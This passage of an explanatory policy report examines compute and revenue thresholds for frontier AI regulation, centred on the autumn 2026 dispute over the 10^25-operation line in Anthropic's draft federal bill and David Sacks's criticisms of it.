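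A relative line only goes up unless the regulator changes the width of the band. It moves with budgets but doesn't account for changes in algorithms. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between an absolute and a relative line depends partly on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. An absolute line fits the American laws better because they define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage. A relative line makes more sense for deciding which models government testers should examine first, because the testers' time is scarce.

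### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

Where to put the line became a public argument in October 2026. On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The next day David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

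Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which the article puts at roughly 10^27 FLOPs. He argued that the rules would protect the companies they were meant to restrain, because rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

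A compute threshold alone could cover start-ups, since a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many of them can raise. Anthropic's June framework also requires more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft a translation of that framework into legislative language. If the draft kept the financial test, a start-up would have to pay for about 70 runs of 10^25 operations in a year before its spending brought it under the law. If the draft dropped the test, Sacks's description would be much more accurate.

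In the statement, Cimino responded to four other criticisms of the draft but not to Sacks's. One was about "risk thresholds", which Cimino said came directly from California law. The term seems to mean the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic. It can't mean the compute line, because California's is 10^26 and the draft's is different.

The word "eventually" is the harder part of the objection to answer, because fixed dollar amounts, like fixed compute lines, catch more companies as the industry grows. A company with $60 million in AI revenue that triples its sales every year passes $500 million in two years. Before the dispute, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up earning $500 million a year. WIRED was less sure, since a competitive model now costs billions of dollars and a handful of promising start-ups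 might soon reach $500 million in revenue. A company with sales that high can certainly afford to write a safety framework, though whether it is still a start-up is partly a matter of opinion.

Anthropic's test is narrower than existing law for one group of start-ups. A young company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $400 million a year and has few customers is a frontier developer in California and would be one under H.R. 9925, but it would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework.

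Advocates of stronger regulation also criticized the draft, mostly over matters other than the compute line. But Hashim's complaint that the draft is too rigid is relevant to updating. The Commerce Department could never set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

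The financial test answers Sacks's objection, but because a developer must meet it as well as the compute test, it can exempt a small company with a capable model. Anthropic itself described Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as a rival to Mythos in hacking, yet Z.ai would meet neither financial test on its accounts up to mid-2025. The company has grown since, but on those figures Anthropic's framework would not cover it, however much compute it used.
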